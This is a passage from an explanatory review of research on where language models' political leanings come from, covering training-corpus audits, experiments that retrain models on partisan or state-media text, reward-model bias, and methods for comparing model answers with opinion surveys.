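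Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. It identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from a training corpus, it identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. When it labelled something left-leaning, it was correct 83% of the time in the first test and 97% in the second. Correcting Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 using the error rates from either test raises it to 2.2 or 2.3, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

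Mislabeling neutral documents as political could matter more. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles, and about 94% of a corpus is neutral. It should make far fewer mistakes on recipes and product manuals than on news. But if even 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents were mislabeled as political, they would make up about a sixth of the documents counted as leaning. If those mistakes fell mostly on one side, the ratio would shift.

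The ratio also varies with the version of the corpus. The same team found 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Dolma 3's 2024 predecessor, which the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2.

### What the correlation with model answers shows

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models. They used 239 policy statements from websites that match European voters to parties, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They combined six wordings of each statement, including a negated and a reversed one, with twelve sets of instructions, and each model answered all 72 versions 30 times. They averaged the answers into a score from −1 to 1 on each of eight policy issues, which measures how consistently the model supports or opposes that policy. Varying the wording and instructions helps separate a model's political lean from effects of the question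 format.

For the corpora, another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed the same eight policies. The score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the score is (839 − 217) ÷ 1,056 = 0.59.

The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its training data. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.92 in the base model and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Because OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, Ceron and colleagues conclude that most of the match arises in pretraining. Comparisons with opinion surveys provide a separate test of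 what post-training adds.

Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence that models learn their opinions issue by issue from their corpora. It is based on only eight issues, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.46 to 0.98. Supporting the policy is also the left-wing position on four of the issues (welfare, environment, liberal society and open foreign policy) and the right-wing position on the other four. If a corpus and a model both lean left overall, both will score high on the first four and low on the rest, and the correlation will be high even if the model didn't learn its opinions issue by issue.

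Based on the published counts, a model that had learned nothing about individual issues and took the left-wing side on all eight with equal firmness would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly above the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. The correlation therefore shows mainly that the data and the models lean the same way, so the eight issues together provide little more than one observation.

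It also cannot show that a model took its lean from its own corpus. The pretraining corpora closely resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight issues and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile. Given that last figure, Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Law and order has the weakest lean both in most of the corpora and in the models' answers, which hints that models learn their lean on individual issues from the training text. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations do not establish a cause.

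*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) has more data points and also compares models with the public. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. In an earlier survey, between 1,500 and 2,158 people had given their view of each ruling. One case was about whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court ruled for the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

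Xu and colleagues searched five public corpora by keyword for documents on each case and had the model Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the ruling. They then asked eight models 30 times for their view of each case. The models' answers closely followed the leanings of the corpora but did not correlate strongly with the opinions of the survey respondents. If the corpora had represented the public well, the models should have matched both.

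Several features of the design weaken this result. Only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus that the researchers searched. It approximated the training data of the others, except for two models whose training data were unknown. Llama 3 70B judged the documents but was also one of the eight models tested, so if it tended to read its own views into the documents, its answers would match the corpora for that reason alone. Its ratings also agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.68 on 80 documents). Documents with the keywords for a Supreme Court case probably include many news reports and legal commentaries, so heavy posters may have written little of the text that the models resembled.

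### Who wrote the left-leaning pages

The same doubt applies to the larger audit. A left-leaning document may come from a prolific Reddit user, or from a reporter, a university press office, a charity or a government agency. Ceron and colleagues did not sort documents by type of author or count how many came from the same person, so a left-leaning corpus is not evidence that heavy posters caused the lean.

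One of their checks indicates that professional news accounts for part of the lean. They took 94 of the most visited US news outlets and classed each as left or right according to which kind of article human readers had found in it more often. By this measure, 74 of the outlets (79%) leaned left. They then counted the documents from these outlets in each corpus. The left-leaning group supplied 86% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. The news in these corpora is thus about as lopsided as the list of outlets, or slightly more so.

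Ceron and colleagues call this a check without a classifier, although they applied it only to documents that their classifier had already marked as left or right. That restriction makes it possible to estimate the 94 outlets' share of politically leaning documents, which appears to be about a third in RefinedWeb and a fifth in Dolma 3. Including smaller news sites and foreign newspapers would raise these shares.

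But news from big outlets cannot be the whole explanation. In Dolmino 3, those outlets supply only about 2% of the politically leaning documents, and left-leaning documents still outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.66 to one. Heavy posters may have written some of the rest, as may academics, campaigners and the small group of volunteers who write most of Wikipedia.

The line between a heavy poster and a professional writer is also less sharp in the formula than in everyday speech. A columnist who publishes a thousand words a day has a very large w, and if columnists as a group differ politically from their readers, their text skews a corpus just as prolific posters' text does. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because limiting how much any one account contributes would reduce the influence of people who post constantly on a forum but would do little about a newsroom in which a hundred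 reporters each write a moderate amount.

Forum pages usually carry usernames, so researchers with an open corpus can test whether heavy posters add to the left lean of forum text. If the lean is stronger among more active users, heavy posters are adding to it. If it is the same at every level of activity, as Democratic identification nearly was on Twitter in 2018, it comes from who joins the forum, and how much they post makes little difference.

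## Experiments that change the training text

Training corpora and models' answers lean the same way, and an experiment can test whether the text causes the lean in the answers. Researchers train copies of one model on different text and ask them all the same questions, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the text.

Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most research groups, so nearly all of these experiments start from a finished model and train it further. Some continue pretraining on text the researchers chose, which imitates how heavy posters may affect a model. Others imitate the developers' post-training.

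### Partisan tweets, subreddits and encyclopaedias

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) sorted about 255,000 US Twitter users into Democrats and Republicans by the politicians they followed, then trained a separate copy of a small GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from each side. The tweets stopped on 10 April 2020, the day a national academic survey began asking 3,080 adults to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. The models therefore could not have learned the survey's results.

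Each model completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and software scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. Jiang and colleagues then checked whether the party whose model was more positive was also the party whose supporters gave the higher rating in the survey. The two matched for 97% of the 30 items, averaged over five runs. Always guessing "Democrats" would have been right for 70%.

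Simpler methods did nearly as well. Searching the tweets for a person's surname and scoring the results reached 93%, about one item fewer. GPT-3, a larger model with no extra training, also reached 93% with the best prompt Jiang and colleagues used to make it speak as a Democrat or a Republican. In one check, about two thirds of the tweets the trained models produced were copied from their training data.

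The test measured only which party was warmer towards someone, so it could not show whether tweets exaggerate the distance between the parties. One example suggests that they do. In the survey, Republicans and Democrats rated Anthony Fauci, the infectious-disease official, within 8.4 points of each other. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely word was "hero", while the Republican model's was "liar", with "hero" third. Both models also ranked Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, quite highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to Twitter's unrepresentative users.

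Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, assembled six corpora of similar size, with left, centre and right versions of both Reddit and news text, and removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. They pretrained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, further on each corpus. Then they gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative).

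Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning subreddits, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller:

| Text used to train RoBERTa further | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

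Posts by ordinary users moved RoBERTa's social score two and a half times as far as a similar amount of news did. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because political discussion on social media concentrates on "culture war" subjects. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model to the ends of the scale. The researchers also split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text.

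These results show that a community's posts can change a model's answers, but not whether its heaviest posters are responsible, because Feng and colleagues sorted the text by subreddit and outlet and did not separate frequent from occasional writers. The two models are also tiny by current standards, and the questionnaire requires them to take a position on every statement.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to larger models with a tighter control. The researchers took 52,304 subjects covered by both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that the AI model Grok generates and that another study found to be further to the right than Wikipedia. They trained separate copies of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, on the two sets of articles. Simulated users with different political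 outlooks then argued with each copy for five turns, and other models judged whether it accepted their arguments.

After training on Wikipedia articles, the smaller Qwen3 model (8 billion parameters) accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' arguments, after adjustment for other differences between them. After training on Grokipedia articles, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the left's advantage was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Both sets of articles covered the same subjects, so the difference must come from how they were written. Nobody has tested whether training that changes whose arguments a model accepts also changes its picture of voters.

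### Chinese state media

Chinese state media provide the best evidence that political text already in real corpora influences models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports six linked studies. The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, by comparing five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was up to 24%.

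Companies do not publish the training text of most commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested those models for memorised text. They gave the models the first half of phrases distinctive to state media, and the models produced the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time. The rate was at least as high as for phrases from the general Chinese web, which suggests that commercial models are trained on state media too.

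Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated documents. They then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

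The effect also appeared in other languages. It was largest in languages that have writing systems similar to Chinese and so share more tokens with it. A model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so training text in one language can change its answers in another.

If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, and they were. Nine annotators blindly compared pairs of answers to the same question and rated the Chinese one more favourable 75.3% of the time. The pattern also appeared with questions from real chatbot users, was stronger in larger models and extended to prompts about Russia and North Korea. In 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, answers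 in the local language and in English were much the same.

The published audits date from 2023 and 2024, and the team has since rerun its core studies on current models. Every model it tested was still more pro-government in Chinese than in English on Chinese leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with how much more pro-government the answers were than in English. Newer models also completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, favoured the government in both languages, so comparing languages can miss influence that has spread to all of them.

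The audits alone are weak evidence that state text causes the gap, because ordinary Chinese citizens may also write favourably about their government, and a company may train its assistant differently for different languages. The Llama-2 experiment rules out these explanations for one model by showing that state text is enough to shift its answers. It is still uncertain how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state text.

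### Why scattered heavy posters have less influence

Llama-2 learned to predict additional documents from one source, which contained no instructions to the model or ratings of its answers, and its answers moved towards that source's views. This supports the idea behind the worry about heavy posters, that whoever supplies more of the text has more influence on the model.

A state press, however, is close to the worst case in the posting formula, because one institution decides both how much text appears and what it says. Heavy posters form their opinions separately, and many of them disagree.

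Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about a political leader, and 240 of them come from the state, which is about the highest share that Waight and colleagues found. If all 240 praise the leader and the other 760 are evenly divided, 62% of the documents are favourable. If the 240 instead come from heavy posters who each write the same amount, and 60% of those posters like the leader, the favourable share is 52.4%. Compared with an even split, the same volume of text produces an error of 12 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

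A state can also limit what everyone else publishes, so the remaining 760 documents are unlikely to be evenly divided. It can have many outlets print the same wording, which makes that wording easier for a model to memorise. Waight and colleagues call this kind of power over the production of training data "institutional influence". On Reddit or X, by contrast, opponents can reply, and their replies may also enter the corpus.

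Heavy posters would be more like a state press if they coordinated, or if they all cared about a subject few other people write about. A small group could then supply a large share of the relevant text, all of it on one side. Journalists, pollsters and both parties' supporters write constantly about national elections, so heavy posters can probably do less there than the Chinese experiment suggests.

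### Changing what happens in post-training

Experiments on post-training data show that a political lean can also appear without any political text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers, so any lean in its scores is likely to reach the assistant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on human preferences gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

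Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of raters' opinions by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. Their four datasets contained science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts generated by AI models. They removed the little political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models still scored the left-leaning statements higher. The larger models usually leaned further left.

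Style was one possible explanation. If false and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might score right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple model that uses only short runs of words. Its lean was similar to the larger models' on the AI-generated facts but had no clear relation to theirs on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

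The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, although on taxation the reward models preferred right-leaning statements. Left-leaning statements on climate may score higher because they agree with the scientific evidence, but this would not explain the result on labour unions. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which issues are politically charged. If so, training on neutral facts brought out something the models had already learned, and a difference between a base model and its assistant does not prove that the lean began in post-training.

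Developers can also deliberately shift a model's political opinions. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to teach copies of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 to agree with one side and disagree with the other. They trained each copy on 20,000 examples.

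Both models' questionnaire answers moved in the intended direction on most of eight policy issues, in German, French, Spanish and Italian as well as English, although all the training was in English. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. Training had less effect on the summaries the models wrote in their own words. Almost all versions still leaned left in these, although the right-trained ones leaned left the least.

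Training can also teach models political positions more specific than left and right. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models better at representing such positions, though neighbouring ones remained hard to tell apart. Adding explicit instructions about the ideology to the prompt improved the fine-tuned models only slightly. Chatbot developers do not normally train on manifestos, so these experiments show what post-training can do, but not what it did in any particular product.

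Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much effect post-training has. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on a measure of how favourable they are towards China. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and post-training moved all six away from it. The base version of Qwen, whose pretraining text is mostly Chinese, scored −0.15 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and the post-trained version scored +2.91. The seventh base model, GLM 4, already had strong preferences, which post-training reduced. The paper suggests that GLM 4's public "base" version may have been trained on example instructions before its release.

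Pretraining text alone doesn't easily explain this result. If a corpus full of Chinese state media had been enough, Qwen's base model should have favoured China. The result can still be compatible with the Llama-2 experiment, because text might make a model more positive about Chinese leaders and institutions without giving it a general preference for China. But the result means a Chinese chatbot's lean may come mostly from its developer.

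*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues nearly the opposite about partisan politics in the United States. It claims that post-training conceals a structure learned earlier. The researchers strengthened features (patterns of activity inside the model that they had linked to particular content). When they strengthened one linked to anti-Biden rhetoric and gave a prompt about diversity programmes, the base model wrote dismissively, while the post-trained version wrote balanced text. An internal measure of partisanship still moved by the same amount in both. Strengthening the feature did not change either model's advice on cooking a steak.

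On this account, alignment training kept the partisan structure from affecting the model's output but did not remove it. If so, a chatbot's neutral answer would be poor evidence that its pretraining text was balanced, and further training or an unusual prompt might bring the lean back. However, the evidence comes from one model and from changes to its internals that ordinary users cannot make.

### When the number of documents explains little

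*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a case where counting documents does not predict what models prefer. The researchers gave 12 models from six developers pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names attached, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, mostly for left-leaning and centrist outlets. With real articles on 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names between stories also changed which stories the models chose.

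Khan and colleagues then searched ten pretraining corpora for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. Critics of Fox News may well have written many of these documents, in which case more text about an outlet would lower its ranking. A raw count cannot distinguish praise from criticism, which was also a problem in the studies that counted tweets. These results are a reason not to rely on the number of mentions, but what the mentions express could still affect the rankings.

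The comparison is also observational, since Khan and colleagues did not change any training text. They found that two models with the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, had markedly different preferences after different post-training, which suggests that some of the variation comes from post-training.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text. They used OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute has published the training documents in order and copies of the model saved during training. They could therefore return to an early copy, edit the next batch of documents and train the model on the edited version. Exact repeats of a run gave slightly different results, so they ran each version three to five times.

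Most of the tests by Nadkarni and colleagues concern facts, such as the capital of France. If a model learned this fact during a particular batch, they replaced every document in the batch that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". For all the facts together, these documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, up to 44% of the batch. Adding relevant documents to an earlier batch helped the model learn facts sooner, but it still got some of them wrong.

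The model evidently learned facts from sources that the search did not identify, such as earlier batches or several documents that each gave part of the answer. Opinions may be even harder to isolate, because a corpus can convey what Republicans think about immigration without any document stating it. Removing one forum's political threads could therefore leave much of their influence in place.

In a test closer to social attitudes, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned professions with strong gender stereotypes. The model then relied less on those stereotypes to determine whom a pronoun referred to. Changing the content of documents can therefore alter a model's bias even if their number stays the same.

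### Adding text to a model and removing a community

Most of the experiments on political text add documents to a model that has already finished pretraining, which can exaggerate the documents' effect. The 6,400 state-media documents were the only text used in the extra training. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they totaled 6.4 million tokens, about three millionths of the 2 trillion on which Meta had pretrained Llama 2. In ordinary pretraining, they would be mixed with billions of other documents, many of which would push the model in different directions.

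Experiments that add text can also understate the effect of a community whose posts have been in the corpus all along. Feng and colleagues found that extra training rarely shifted their models much, and they suggest that a lean acquired in the original pretraining is hard to change. Because these experiments can err in either direction, they don't show what a model would output about voters if its developer had left out the heaviest posters from the start.

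The direct test is to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without one community's posts, then compare their political answers. Researchers have done parts of this test. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on only one party's tweets. With the best prompt, these matched the survey on 91% of the items, compared with 97% for versions that first had GPT-2's ordinary pretraining. Because this experiment removed everything except one community's posts, it cannot show how much one community matters among many.

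In a 2023 study cited by Nadkarni and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues removed every document linking the terms in a set of factual questions. These documents made up 30% of the corpus, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

The closest experiment on social attitudes is in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which uses very small models that take little compute to retrain. About 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing all of them significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement came from removing the toxic text, not from shrinking the corpus. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning reduced bias only a little.

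A political version would need the same control, comparing a model that loses the heaviest posters' text with one that loses an equal amount of text from occasional posters. No published study appears to have removed an online community from pretraining, by either method, and then measured the model's political opinions or its picture of the electorate.

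## Models' own answers compared with opinion surveys

Nobody has retrained a large model after removing the heaviest posters' writing from its training data, but researchers can ask existing models poll questions and compare their answers with those of different groups of people. If heavy posters shape a model's opinions, its answers should be closer to those posters' views than to the public's, even in a base model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

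### Measuring the distance to a group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the method that most later studies follow. They gave models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, on topics from abortion to automation, with a letter for each option. They measured the probability each model gave to each letter as the next token, left out the refusal option, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They treated a 40% probability for "A" like 40% of people choosing A in a poll.

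They compared these figures with the real answers of the whole US sample and of 60 population groups. Most survey options run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move on average to turn one set of percentages into the other. If everyone in a group chooses "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away and a model that answers "not at all" is three steps away. Measures that ignore this order would treat both as equally wrong.

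Suppose a group and a model answer a four-option question like this:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Group, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 100 points, so answers have to move one step on average. The most an answer could move is three steps, so the distance is a third of the maximum and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. The published scores are averages over all the questions.

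### Nine models and 60 groups

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and none matched the US public's opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Judging by what the developers had published, four of the nine were base models. These came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. The scores for one base model and one post-trained model show what this shift consisted of:

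| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

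After post-training, the model's answers were further from those of every group, including liberals. Liberals were the closest group only because the model's agreement with them had fallen less than its agreement with conservatives.

Much of the loss came from a lack of variety. The model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within one party. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers tended to match the most common answer among liberals and moderates, so comparing only majority views would have made it look like a good match for Democrats.

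However, AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, and on religion even OpenAI's liberal-leaning models were closest to conservatives. Some groups scored low with all nine models, including people over 65, Mormons, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Older people may write less of the web's text, and they were also nearly absent from the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, so either could explain their low scores.

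### How much of the shift comes from post-training

A skew from pretraining should be easiest to see in the base models, but their results do not match the politics of heavy posters. Most of the heavy political posters in Pew's Twitter data called themselves very liberal or very conservative. All four base models gave answers closest to those of moderates, and three of the four were closer to conservatives than to liberals. For davinci, the scores of the best-matched and worst-matched ideological groups were only 0.024 apart, the equivalent of 7 people in 100 moving their answer by one step on a four-option question.

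Since the liberal shift appeared in post-trained models, Santurkar and colleagues looked at who had rated the answers used in post-training. The raters described in OpenAI's earlier paper were mostly young and college-educated, similar to the groups that its post-trained models matched. But OpenAI had not published the data or the raters behind its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues did not claim that the raters' opinions had passed into the models. OpenAI had also built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than post-training.

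Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy that Pew had asked in September 2019. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words rather than with a letter, and another model matched each reply to one of the four survey options. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models had instructions to reflect the full range of American opinion, which should have helped them match the survey.

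The table below gives the models' scores against the US public as a whole, on Santurkar's scale. The last column gives the post-trained models' scores when the researchers asked them directly what percentage of Americans chose each option.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers | Post-trained model's estimate of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
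| Olmo 3 7B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Same probability for every option | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Post-training moved the models' answers further from the public's in all three pairs, though only slightly in the smallest pair. The main cause was again a lack of variety. Two replies from a post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as two replies from its base model, and making the output more random did not fix this.

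The last column matters more for a model's picture of the public. The post-trained Olmo 3 32B gave answers of its own that were less like Americans' than an even spread would be, yet it estimated Americans' answers fairly well. A model's own answers are therefore a poor guide to what it would output about voters. (The 2019 results were public long before developers trained these models, so some of the estimates may be recall.)

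The distances do not show which way the answers moved, so Ceron and colleagues' results on eight policy issues are more useful here. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but more weakly, and it had no statistically significant position on two of the issues. The example answers used in its post-training expressed a stronger position than the pretraining text on five of the issues, which may be why the lean became stronger.

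### Letters, order and evenly spread answers

Giving every option the same probability scored 0.82 in the table above, not far below the base models. On a second measure, which ignores the order of the options, two of Grief-Albert and colleagues' three base models were only slightly closer to the public than this even spread, and the third was slightly further away. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that even spreads explain most of what earlier studies had found.

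Researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions ask for facts, such as a person's sex or whether they have health insurance, and the researchers had answers from 3.2 million people. They read the models' answers from the letters labelling the answer choices, as Santurkar and colleagues had.

The models favoured the letter "A" whatever it stood for. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether a person gave birth in the past year. It puts 82% on "A. Yes" and 11% on "B. No". With the options swapped, it puts 80% on "A. No" and 15% on "B. Yes". Rescaling each pair to total 100% and averaging the two orders gives "yes" a probability of 52%, although most people answer "no". A researcher who used only the first order would have concluded that the model's answers implied a very high birth rate.

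Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders in this way for every question. The base models' answers were then spread almost perfectly evenly on all of them, whatever the model's size or training text. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but overall each was still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, which resembled people most, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. For a 2023 version of the paper, which covered 39 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had models fill in whole questionnaires. A simple classifier could tell these from real ones with at least 97% accuracy for every model except GPT-4, for which it was 92% accurate.

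A model that spreads its answers evenly favors no option, but it still appears to represent some groups better than others. If it gives each of four options 25%, it scores 0.83 against the group in the first example, which answered 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and 0.64 against a group that answered 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in the Pew surveys that models come closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. People with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and Santurkar's base models seemed to match these groups. People over 65 and widowed people have the least even answers, and they are among the groups that no model matched. One could have predicted these results from the survey data without running a model. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options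 in other orders, but the pattern holds with or without shuffling.

The same effect may explain a puzzling result about reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned the scores of seven open reward models into probabilities for Pew's options. The models best matched people from the American South with little formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. These groups are nearly the opposite of the well-paid liberals whom OpenAI's assistants resembled, and the result does not fit Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models prefer left-leaning statements. But if a reward model gives every option a similar score, its probabilities will be nearly even, and it will seem to match the groups whose answers are most evenly spread.

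*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared four families of open models with the World Values Survey. Its conclusions depended on whether the models reasoned before answering, how the researchers selected the output, and which distance measure they used.

This challenge is strongest against the base-model results. It removes the evidence that base models resemble any particular group, but it does not show that their training text was balanced, because a model that cannot handle lettered options will give evenly spread answers whatever it learned about politics. Grief-Albert and colleagues saw this in the base version of Qwen3 14B, which was close to an even spread when they read its letter choices and clearly better when it answered in its own words.

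The liberal shift is harder to dismiss as an artifact. A group's answers are equally even whichever model they are compared with, so liberals can move from the middle of the ranking to the top only if the model's answers change too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this change could come from models favoring certain answer letters or positions, and they found three Llama chat models whose unusual matches disappeared when the options were shuffled. But a model that gives an approving answer about Biden 99% of the time is not giving even answers, and Santurkar and colleagues' findings held when they shuffled the options.

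### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) agree that models are poor substitutes for survey respondents, but attribute this to what they call machine bias. On each question, a model's answers cover only a small part of the range of people's answers, and that part varies at random from one question to the next. They propose this as an alternative to two existing views: the "representativity" thesis, that models can stand in for a population, and the "social bias" thesis, that models speak for particular social groups. The idea that heavy posters dominate a model's opinions is a version of the social bias thesis.

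*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes how Boelaert and colleagues compared models with people in each demographic group, using three rounds of the World Values Survey from 1995 to 2018. The four questions they used asked how happy people are, where they stand politically, how often they attend religious services, and whether they trust others. Most of the models' predictions were mediocre or worse. A simple statistical model based on demographic traits did better, and randomly shuffled survey answers did only slightly worse.

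Boelaert and colleagues found that models' errors did not consistently point towards the same social group, as they should if models reflected the views of one group, such as educated liberals. *Synthetic social data* (2025) takes this as contradicting the assumption that models mainly reflect dominant social groups.

However, four questions are very few to support a claim that the errors are random, and only one is about politics. Heavy posters may be less happy, more religious or less trusting than other people, and nobody has compared the models' answers with theirs. Errors that came entirely from who writes online could look random to a researcher who didn't know how those writers would answer each question. The comparison was also made group by group, so it is more relevant to simulated respondents than to a model's own answers.

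The two challenges, that models' answers are too even and that they are too narrow, can both hold for the same model. If a model always picks "A", its answers to any one version of a question do not vary, but they are perfectly even when averaged over every order of the options. The findings may also describe different models, since evenness is most complete in base models and the narrow range is typical of post-trained ones.

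### Testing the explanations on partisan questions

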